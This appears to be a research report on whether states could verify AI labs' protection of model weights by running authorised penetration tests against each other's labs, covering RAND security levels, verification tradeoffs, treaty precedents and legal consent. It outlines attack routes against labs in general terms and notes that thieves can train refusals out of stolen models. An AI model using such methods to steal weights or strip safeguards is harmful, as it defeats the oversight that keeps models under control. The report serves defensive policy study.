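# Verifier-run penetration tests as evidence about AI lab security

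## AI model weights, state attackers and penetration tests

A verifier-run penetration test is an authorised attempt by one state to break into another state's artificial intelligence (AI) labs, to find out whether a thief could do the same. Such tests could help states check whether others are keeping international agreements. The host state is the state whose labs are attacked, the verifying state, or verifier, is the state that wants the evidence, and the red team is the people or AI agents who carry out the attack. No state is publicly known to have run such a test on an AI lab. The idea combines the existing practices of inspecting states under arms-control treaties and hiring hackers to attack a company before criminals do.

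### What a thief would take

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given suitable chips. RAND (2024), an American research organisation whose report supplies much of the field's vocabulary, focused on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. The report put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a little less than a word).

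Theft also removes the developer's control over the model. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, pointed out that a lab's monitoring of its users doesn't help once somebody else runs the model on their own machines. A thief can also train out the refusals that the lab trained into the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that this takes relatively few training examples and leaves the model's abilities intact.

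Theft of model weights could undo an agreement about who may hold a capability. Under a plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), Washington and Beijing would lead a group of states that limits how large AI training runs can be. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text for a ban on superintelligent AI, would go further by barring states outside the treaty from owning the chips or doing the AI work that members may keep under supervision. Both proposals control how models are created, but a thief who has the weights of a powerful model does not need to train one.

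When Rodriguez raised the objection that a stolen model soon goes out of date, Nevo answered that a thief might still gain years of advantage, and that somebody who wants the model for "something terrible" won't care that a better one exists a few months later. The objection is even weaker under an agreement that slows or halts AI progress, because a stolen model then stays near the frontier for as long as the agreement holds.

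A state also has less obvious reasons to care whether others steal its rival's model weights. Suppose states A and B agree that each may keep a few powerful models under guard and that neither will let anyone else have them. If a criminal group or a third state copies A's weights, B faces a new holder of the capability that is not bound by the agreement, even if A acted in good faith. B may also suspect that A could give a model to an ally and claim it was stolen. A has its own reasons to prevent theft, but it may spend less on security than B would like because part of the harm falls on B.

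B also cannot count on A to notice a theft. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and according to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds operation, in which a group backed by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a routine software update. The group had about 14 months of undetected access to organisations including the Pentagon and Microsoft.

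*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses a closely related case, in which one state gives another AI knowledge under an agreement and may want proof that the receiver protects it against theft by others. The paper says much the same about finished models, which the receiver would have to guard with verifiable controls on staff, data centres and internal networks. Much the same reasoning applies to two rivals who each guard their own models.

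### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

The security a lab needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should withstand the attacker class of the same number. For each level, RAND also lists the minimum protective measures a lab would need, including security tests. The SL5 entry mentions zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

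| Class and level | Attackers | Security testing that RAND lists at this level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Internal reviews |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Mandatory external reviews; rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing, including of buildings; an elite outside red team with substantial funding and access to designs and code |
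| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Red teams with experience of intelligence agencies; automated and manual attempts to extract the weights |
| OC5, SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Active search for zero-days and other crucial flaws |

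These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. The specialists then helped rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND placed measures against a given attack at the lowest level where that attack scored above 1, then adjusted the placements after further consultation. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a lab that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

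The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's definitions are also more tentative at the top of the scale. An SL1 system "can likely" thwart its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND also warned that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a treaty that only required "SL4" would leave much of what compliance means open to dispute.

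In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wants to make the level attainable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written for the group in March 2026, assumes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, state infrastructure and access that took decades to build. A thousand people working for two years put in 2,000 person-years, compared with ten for a red team of twenty working for six months. Mostly because of this difference, we learn much less about such an attacker from a red team's failure to break in than from its success.

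The proposed defence would keep models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The machines that handle the weights would sit in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building and running only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave should keep the weights in even if every other measure fails. The Task Force wants labs to have this option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It leaves open whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. An agreement that took effect much before 2028 could hardly require a host to meet SL5.

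### Where the labs stand

The best current estimates put the leading labs at around SL3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3.

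This is anonymous testimony about unpublished reviews, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what others have said. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, put most frontier labs in May 2025 somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some much lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate, since no lab had stated its level publicly. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It recounts a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the group got in by an ordinary route. These estimates may not be independent, because few people are in a position to know.

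Companies are spending time and money on the problem. Anthropic said in its prospectus that safeguards against model theft had delayed frontier training by more than a month (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model and said the delay could grow if the company's progress on security by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Still, if the estimates are roughly right, a red team that convincingly imitated a leading intelligence service would probably get in today. The verifier would then learn much the same thing that the labs' own reviewers already seem to be telling the labs. Such tests become more informative once a host claims SL4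 or better.

### Audits, scans and attacks

"Security testing" covers several activities that yield quite different evidence. An audit compares a lab's security practices with a written standard. The auditor might check whether the rules limit who can read the weights, then sample the access records to see whether staff follow them. In a vulnerability scan, software checks the lab's machines for known flaws, such as a server that lacks last month's update. A scan finds only the flaws in its catalogue, so it misses zero-days and employees open to a bribe.

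In a penetration test, a red team tries to break into an organisation's systems. It might trick an employee into giving up a password, use it to reach a badly configured server, and continue until it reaches an agreed objective or runs out of time. Ordinary commercial tests tend to be short and to cover a fixed list of systems, and the defenders often know about them. In a threat-led penetration test, the red team starts from intelligence about how particular real attackers work, then uses their methods against live systems for weeks or months. Only a few people on the host's side, called the control group, know about the test. European financial supervisors already require major banks to undergo these tests.

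(AI companies also use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model say or do something harmful. That is a test of the model's behaviour and has no bearing on whether someone can steal it.)

Nevo argues that nobody can show from first principles that a system is secure, or write a set of questions that would settle it, because a single bad line of code can undermine everything else. A talented team looking for that line is one of the best checks available, which is the case for running a penetration test even though an audit is cheaper and less disruptive. Gekker and colleagues make the related point that organisations end up optimising for the checklist when an audit never tests real outcomes. Audits still have better coverage, because an auditor can go through the whole list, while a red team needs only one way in and may never examine the other defences.

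Test attacks vary widely in quality, though. According to Gekker and colleagues, organisations frequently give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to make anyone fix what the teams find. Commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 ones, at a price, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. Several of these writers work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI labs, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. The admission about OC5 is easier to believe because it goes against that interest.

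### What labs have agreed to

Most of the rules that bind the labs are ones they wrote themselves. Since 2023, the larger developers have published safety frameworks that set out what protections they will add as their models become more capable. The August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on the security of model weights in 11 companies' policies. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale to recommend a security level, from SL2 to SL4, for each of its capability thresholds.

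Companies can also revise these commitments. According to the essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic added an exclusion to its security standard just before it had to meet that standard, presumably because it could not meet the old one. The essay calls DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible but notes that DeepMind published no justification for it, and that OpenAI did not say which attackers it believed it could keep out. Such promises are hard for a foreign government to use because the company sets the standard, assesses itself against it and decides how much to publish.

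Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to naming the kinds of attacker their security should withstand. The code also provides for independent security reviews and red-teaming where the risks call for them. Signing is voluntary, and the company arranges the tests. Neither the frameworks nor the code requires a lab to admit penetration testers chosen by a foreign government.

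### How much anyone has proposed

All the parts of this idea have been published, but separately. Gekker and colleagues call for government-led red-teaming of frontier AI companies, because a government can use real intelligence about attackers to design a better test than a commercial firm could. Thiergart likewise suggests that policymakers support red-teaming by the intelligence community. In both proposals, the lab's own government does the testing, and the purpose is to help the lab improve. Nevo comes a little closer to verification, insisting that a company whose security matters to outsiders must use a third-party team because its own employees cannot credibly vouch for it.

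Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) includes an audit of data-centre security among the mechanisms it surveys, and lists protecting weights against theft among the work that has to start early. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns devices that would enforce an agreement's rules on AI chips, argues that member states would have their intelligence agencies look for attempts to subvert those devices. This argument does not cover the labs' defences against theft. A 2026 document from IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies write guidelines for protecting weights and, separately, that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

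Literature searches found no proposal for a foreign state to attack a working AI lab by agreement. One may exist in classified work or in a language other than English, but the idea is not a familiar option in the published debate. Anyone who wants such a scheme therefore has to build it from related practices.

The closest parallel in treaty drafting is probably the definition of "national technical means" in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The phrase covers the tools a state uses to monitor others on its own, traditionally satellites and intercepted signals, and the draft adds "cyber". That would give hacking some recognition as a way of checking compliance, but it would not provide an invitation to a particular lab or agreed limits on what the hackers do there. Harack and colleagues distinguish this kind of unilateral verification, which needs no help from the state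 being monitored, from cooperative verification, which requires both sides to take part. A verifier-run penetration test has features of both. The host consents to it and helps set the terms, as with an inspection, but the testers use the methods of an intelligence service and would otherwise be among the attackers the lab most needs to keep out.

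## Choosing the claim to test, the attackers and the target

Before two states argue about who should attack the lab, they need a security claim specific enough for an attack to refute. "The lab is secure" is too vague to test, because if a good red team breaches the lab, the host can always reply that it never promised to stop attackers like those.

### From "secure" to a bounded claim

A bounded claim names the attacker, the budget, the period and the objective. For an imaginary lab it might read:

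> A team of 40 professional attackers with $2 million and 12 weeks, but no inside help and no more access than a member of the public, cannot copy a one-terabyte flag from any machine that holds the model's weights to a computer outside the lab.

The flag is a harmless planted file that stands in for the weights, so the red team never has to touch the real ones. If the team gets the flag out, the claim is false, but one failed attempt is far from proof that the claim is true.

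It is often harder to verify that something is absent than that it is present. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a lot of evidence of various kinds to prove that it lacks one. The claim that there is no way into a lab is also a claim about absence. Limiting the claim to what one kind of team could do in one period helps because it leaves the verifier less to rule out.

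A team of 40 may sound closer to a state attacker than it is. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives rough numbers for RAND's attacker classes. An OC3 operation has about 10 experienced professionals and up to $1 million. An OC4 operation has about 100 people, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, who work for roughly a year with up to $10 million. Forty people working for 12 weeks put in about nine person-years, so the team in the example has a fifth of the OC4 budget and less than a tenth of the labour. A lab that kept this team out would have decent evidence for SL3 but not much for SL4.

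"No inside help" also rules out bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting a spy hired, and a state that badly wanted the weights would probably try all of these. The two states could add a companion claim with an assumed-breach start, meaning that the attackers begin the test with access, such as an ordinary engineer's account. The host would find that claim harder to uphold, but it's closer to a real operation.

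The claim covers "any machine that holds the weights" because labs need copies to serve customers and recover from failures, and a thief will go for the worst-guarded copy. If the claim covered only the main weight store, the host could spend its whole security budget there. Even with the broader wording, the verifier relies on the host to declare where the copies are, so it needs another way to catch omissions.

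The size of the flag matters when the defence includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave, as in the draft SL5 standard. If the limit were one megabit per second, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, which is about a terabyte, would take 93 days to get out, longer than the 84-day test. A one-megabyte flag would take eight seconds, so capturing it would show that the red team could reach the weights but not that it could steal them.

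Engineers can advise on all these numbers but can't settle them. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Bargaining over 40 attackers or 100 could fail in the same way, since an opponent of the agreement can always describe an attacker slightly stronger than the one in the claim.

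### The transparency-security tradeoff

A realistic test would reassure the verifier the most but also teach it the most about how to break in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of tension is the main obstacle to arms control. The inspected state has to reveal enough for its rival to judge whether it is complying, but not so much that the rival gains a serious military advantage. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack it. If no level of access satisfies both conditions, the states cannot reach a deal, even when both would benefit from one.

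In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. Take first a deal in which A relies only on its own spies. Such a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, V is what B would get if the deal collapsed, S is the surplus the deal creates, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most B could lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that the cheating is detected, and the right side is B's expected gain. Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But what A learns from inspections can also improve its prospects in a conflict, and if it improves them enough, A does better by breaking the deal and using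 that knowledge.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three different settings. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count by espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.

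Penetration tests are an unusually bad case because the red team sets out to learn how to attack the host. Inspectors who visit a missile base learn this only as a by-product. A successful test gives the verifier a working route to the host's weights. The host can close that route once the team reports it, so knowledge of the route stops being useful fairly quickly. Knowledge of the network's layout, the lab's suppliers and how quickly the guards respond will stay useful for longer, and the team gains much of it even when it fails to reach the weights.

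How much this matters depends partly on what the verifier's spies already know. Harack and colleagues observe that if unilateral spying has already revealed everything a verification mechanism might leak, the host loses nothing by accepting the mechanism. A leading intelligence service may already know most of what a test would reveal about a lab at around SL3, but a lab at SL5 would have many more secrets left to lose. The tradeoff therefore gets worse as labs' security improves, which is also when the verifier has most to learn from a test.

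Daley's general remedy for monitoring is what he calls filterability: the parties should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else the monitoring picks up, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. A penetration test can only partly meet this standard. The official result can be a single yes or no about the flag, but the attackers will remember what else they saw. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest AI auditors partly because their memories, unlike people's, can be wiped afterwards. An AI red team run on the host's premises could in principle be wiped the same way, if the host were willing to let a rival's attack software run there and the verifier were willing to leave it behind for the host to study.

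### Who attacks, and what they attack

The two states can also change who learns the host's secrets by changing the attackers or the target.

| Arrangement | What the verifier learns | What the host gives up | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's service attacks the live lab | How the real lab and its staff stand up to a team whose skill and effort the verifier knows | Network layout, defences, reaction times and any flaws the team finds | The verifier could hide a way in or leave a backdoor; the host could tighten security just for the test |
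| The host's service attacks the live lab while the verifier watches | A good deal from a successful test, very little from a failed one | Little if observers see only the result; nearly everything if they follow each step | The host could tell its team to fail |
| A joint or third-country team attacks the live lab | How the real lab stands up to a team that is probably weaker than the best national services | Much the same secrets, but to people with less reason to exploit them | Either state could recruit or hack the testers; members of a joint team could hold back |
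| The verifier attacks a replica or the security equipment alone | Whether the design holds, perhaps against the verifier's best tools, but not how the lab's staff behave | The design | The host could build the replica better than the lab; the verifier could keep a flaw to itself |

A direct attack by the verifier's own intelligence service gives the best evidence, because the verifier doesn't have to take anybody's word for how hard the attackers tried. But the host's monitoring systems would record the team's techniques, and the host could then copy them or defend against them elsewhere. Both sides therefore have reasons to want a weaker test than the claim calls for. The host would also have to give foreign intelligence officers permission to do things that are normally serious crimes.

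A test by the host's own service avoids most of this and has the most developed proposals behind it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government run quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them, using zero-days, physical break-ins and the manipulation of staff. They would also test with insiders' credentials to see whether the defences stop a rogue employee. Labs would have to fix critical findings quickly. A quarterly schedule makes sense whoever attacks, because labs change their systems constantly and a result from March may no longer hold in September.

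Banerjee and Aarne want something similar and cite a precedent. In the Pentagon's 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, an NSA red team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment, and still showed that the defences were inadequate. The findings helped to bring about what eventually became Cyber Command. So a government's own team can expose its government's weaknesses. However, the NSA was reporting to people who wanted to know about the weaknesses and could fix them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend classifying the results of the AI exercises so that they don't help adversaries plan attacks, but in a verification scheme the results are meant for an adversary.

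With a rival watching, the host wants its team to fail, and the observers would struggle to tell an honest failure from a staged one. They could ask to approve the plan of attack and follow every step, but then they would learn nearly as much as if they had carried out the attack themselves. A successful attack would still be believable because it goes against the host's interest, but a verifier looking for reassurance mostly needs to be able to trust the failures.

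A third party could run the tests instead of a rival state. Baker and colleagues, discussing verification in general, expect the inspected state to trust a third party more readily not to steal information or compromise equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. That lack matters more for penetration tests than for most kinds of inspection, because how strongly a failed attack counts as evidence of security depends on the attackers' skill. The countries with the strongest offensive services also tend to be allied with one side or the other. A joint team of American and Chinese experts wouldn't obviously help, since neither group would want to use its best tools in front of the other.

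The middle options people have suggested are fairly modest. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries, though for interviews, not hacking. Daley proposes that a cleared or jointly trusted panel run the more sensitive tests of verification systems, using threat models that both sides agree on in advance. The panel would publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges but protect its methods. Daley concedes that this gives no shared assurance if the parties don't trust the panel to protect their information. A panel that had tested several labs would also hold a list of their flaws, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

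### Attacking a copy

A replica lets the verifier attack without going near a real model. Banerjee and Aarne favour dedicated test infrastructure for the part of their programme in which specialists try to corrupt a model during training, because attacking a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They admit that this makes the test less realistic, and they are not confident that it remains realistic enough. They do not ask for the same restriction on the part about breaking into networks. A test of theft needs it less, because copying a flag damages nothing. The main reason to use a replica for theft is to protect the host's secrets.

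But a replica leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice, such as careless contractors, forgotten servers and controls that an engineer switched off to meet a deadline. An attack on a replica would probably have missed the contractor's access behind the reported Mythos Preview breach. The host might also build the replica to a higher standard than the lab. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centres to examine the hardware and check required security measures. Such inspectors could compare the replica with the lab. Where the design allows it, a neater solution is for the host to build several identical enclosures and let the verifier pick one to attack before the others go into service.

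The verifier could go further and attack only the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway device for AI data centres. Taps on every wire that carries information to or from the outside world would compute short fingerprints of the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the underlying data and check it against them. The device would also remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the traffic. It is meant to stop a state from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but anyone smuggling out weights through those wires would face much the same obstacle. If both states know the design, a copy of the device contains none of the host's secrets, so the verifier can take one home and attack it privately for years, with tools that it would never risk using on a live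 network.

Baker and colleagues call for "world-class red teaming" of verification technology, perhaps through an international competition run by America's standards institute or by intelligence agencies. They would schedule it after the first pilots and before mass production, partly because the people skilled enough to do it have little time. Past attacks on security hardware suggest that the red teams would find flaws. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of a chip component meant to protect secret keys, despite its high security certification. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they could obtain.

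IFP proposes a contest to find flaws. Teams, which might include national AI institutes, would each get a small cluster of AI chips, make mock agreements about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team cheated. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies and other top operators to try to evade the safeguards in a pilot data centre built for verification. These exercises test whether a state can hide what it does with its chips, rather than whether a thief can take the weights, but the same method can also be used to test a device that limits how fast data can leave a weight store.

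Attacks on equipment look like the best place for rivals to start. They put little burden on the host, and they are the only tests discussed here in which a verifier might use its best techniques. But a secure device won't protect the weights in a badly run lab, so a state that wanted assurance about the whole lab would still need some attack on the live systems. A third-country team of moderate skill might be good enough for that, because exploiting careless contractors and forgotten servers doesn't require a zero-day.

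### The verifier's conflict of interest

The verifier wants the host's labs to be secure against theft by others. But its own intelligence services would like to see inside those labs, and security that keeps out other thieves would keep them out too.

Spying on a rival is a way to check its compliance as well as to get its technology. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence activities, including cyber intelligence, as one of six layers of verification for an AI agreement, and they say in an appendix that better AI security might make cyber intelligence harder to use for this purpose. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring foreign computing power, in case a deal comes before the technology for cooperative monitoring is ready. So a verifier that helps its rival reach SL5 may lose a source it relies on to detect cheating. It might privately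 prefer a host that can stop criminals and smaller states but not the verifier itself.

Because of that preference, the verifier might bargain for a claim that involves only a weak attacker, hold back tools it uses for spying, or find a way in and not report it. Putting a different agency in charge would help somewhat, but the best attackers tend to work for spy agencies. The NSA, which would help lead Nevo's exercises, both defends American networks and collects intelligence from foreign ones. Reliable monitoring equipment would reduce the conflict of interest more, because a verifier that can check compliance through agreed devices has less need to break in.

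### The Joint Verification Experiment

Rivals have at least once let each other bring measuring equipment to some of their most sensitive sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but a disagreement over verification procedures delayed its ratification for more than a decade. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to settle the disagreement by experiment. Each country would set off a nuclear explosion on its own soil while teams from both measured the yield on site.

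The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with Soviet scientists and technicians there to take measurements, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The United States wanted to promote CORRTEX, a method that calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. On the day of the second explosion, the US government declared that the experiments had demonstrated the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). The United States was not a neutral judge of a method it favoured, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that the Soviet Union later agreed to a verification protocol and that the treaty came into force in 1990.

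The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Soviets invited the Americans to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk and bore a hole there to their own specifications. The manager of the Nevada site said that the only purpose of its $25 million explosion was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. The two governments were therefore testing the instruments rather than checking whether either had broken the treaty.

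A penetration test is only partly like measuring a bomb's yield. A bomb has a yield whether or not anyone measures it well, and two teams whose figures differ can look for the reason. Two red teams that attack the same lab may get opposite results because one was luckier, and no instrument can show which result reflects the lab. A lab's defenders also do their best to frustrate the attackers, whereas a bomb doesn't react to being measured. And the Americans could keep using CORRTEX after explaining it to the Soviets, but an attacker who shows the host a zero-day usually can't use it again.

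The idea of trying out a method together before a treaty depends on it does carry over. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, mention the experiment as a precedent and consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint AI research. They also warn that cooperation can expose sensitive information and let one side plant backdoors in jointly built infrastructure. Daley wants joint testing to begin before treaty positions harden, but in short cycles, because the international group of scientists that prepared the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban took two decades.

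An AI counterpart could be small. Each state might build the same simple weight store on its own territory, put a flag in it, and let the other state's team attack it with equipment the team brought. Neither store would hold a real model, so a backdoor left behind would do little harm. The two governments would also find out whether they could agree that a team had captured the flag.

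## Getting legal permission for one state to attack another's lab

Even in the small exercise with two simple weight stores, officers of one state would break into computers in another. Without permission, this is a crime under the host state's law and arguably a breach of international law. The two governments can resolve the international law problem by agreement. But under domestic law, legality depends mostly on whether the computer's owner consented, and the machines a frontier lab relies on have many owners, often in several countries.

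### Consent between governments

The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Under Article 20, state B does not wrong state A by doing something A has validly consented to, as long as B stays within the limits of that consent. Rule 19 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, edited by Schmitt, likewise lists consent among the circumstances that excuse an otherwise unlawful cyber operation. Neither text is a treaty, and the manual only gives the views of a group of experts, so two rival states would do better to write the rule into their agreement.

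Lawyers disagree about how far a test would break international law without the host state's consent. Schmitt and Watts describe sovereignty as a state's authority over all property, people and activities on its territory, public or private. CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, a legal analysis from NATO's cyber defence centre, applies the same idea to computer infrastructure, so an attack on a private lab also concerns the host state. But states dispute whether a remote break-in that damages nothing violates a binding rule. Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that a cyber operation can violate, while France and others say it is. Intelligence services hack each other without consent whatever the law is. A test needs consent mainly because the host has to cooperate with it and give up any right to retaliate.

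Consent must be free, clear and actually expressed, before or during the act. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can normally give it for the state. A lab's chief executive can't, and a regional government probably can't either. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate consent. If the verifier concealed that its team was also there to collect intelligence, the host could argue that the whole test was an ordinary intrusion.

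Consent covers only acts within its limits. The Commission gives the example of a state that lets foreign airliners cross its airspace but has not agreed to military transports. Breaking a condition does not always mean acting without consent, though. Foreign troops who fail to pay the agreed rent for their base have done something wrong, but they haven't become an occupying army. Similarly, a red team that files a daily report late has broken a term of the test, whereas a team that attacks a second lab, or carries on for a week after the test ends, has no consent for what it is doing. The agreement should say which terms limit the consent itself, because the two governments are unlikely to agree about it afterwards.

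Under Article 7, the verifying state is responsible for what its officers do even when they exceed their orders. It would have to stop the unauthorised activity and make good the damage. If it refused, the host could respond with proportionate, non-forcible countermeasures. A state that relies on consent also has to show that it stayed within the limits of that consent, so the verifier needs its own complete logs. The host can probably withdraw consent partway through. In a 2005 case about Ugandan troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that withdrawal required no particular formality. Withdrawal might still break the agreement, but a team that kept attacking could no longer rely on the host's consent.

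### What American law requires

The main federal law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally getting into a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access they have. It covers nearly every computer with an internet connection, including those abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. It separately punishes damage, which it defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, so planting a backdoor probably qualifies.

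Subsection (f) exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity, but only by American law enforcement agencies (federal, state and local) and American intelligence agencies. The Act elsewhere defines "government entity" to include foreign countries, but the exemption does not use that term. A lawyer might argue that a Chinese team working under FBI supervision was part of a "protective" activity of the FBI, but few would let a client rely on that argument when deciding whether to travel.

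A promise by the president would not make the test legal under American law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the United States internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress legislates, and that the president cannot give them that force alone. So the United States' consent to a test could be valid under international law while the test remained a crime under American law.

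The simplest remedy is for the lab to authorise the test in writing, since access that the owner has authorised is not a crime under the Act. But the lab may refuse, and it cannot authorise access to machines that other companies control or to classified information that it holds for the government. Anyone who obtains classified information through unauthorised access and passes it to somebody not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison for a first offence.

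Under the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government first asks a factory's owner to admit the international inspectors, and seeks a warrant from a judge if the owner refuses. Owners can also sue the United States for harm the inspectors cause, such as the loss of trade secrets. Congress could pass a similar law for labs, but a judge would have to authorize far more than a factory visit, since the warrant would cover twelve weeks of covert hacking by a rival's intelligence service.

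Outsiders who suffer damage or loss can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They have two years to bring a claim, and a loss of $5,000 within a year is enough. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, so a supplier that noticed the red team and called in specialists could pass that threshold within a day or two.

### Britain and China

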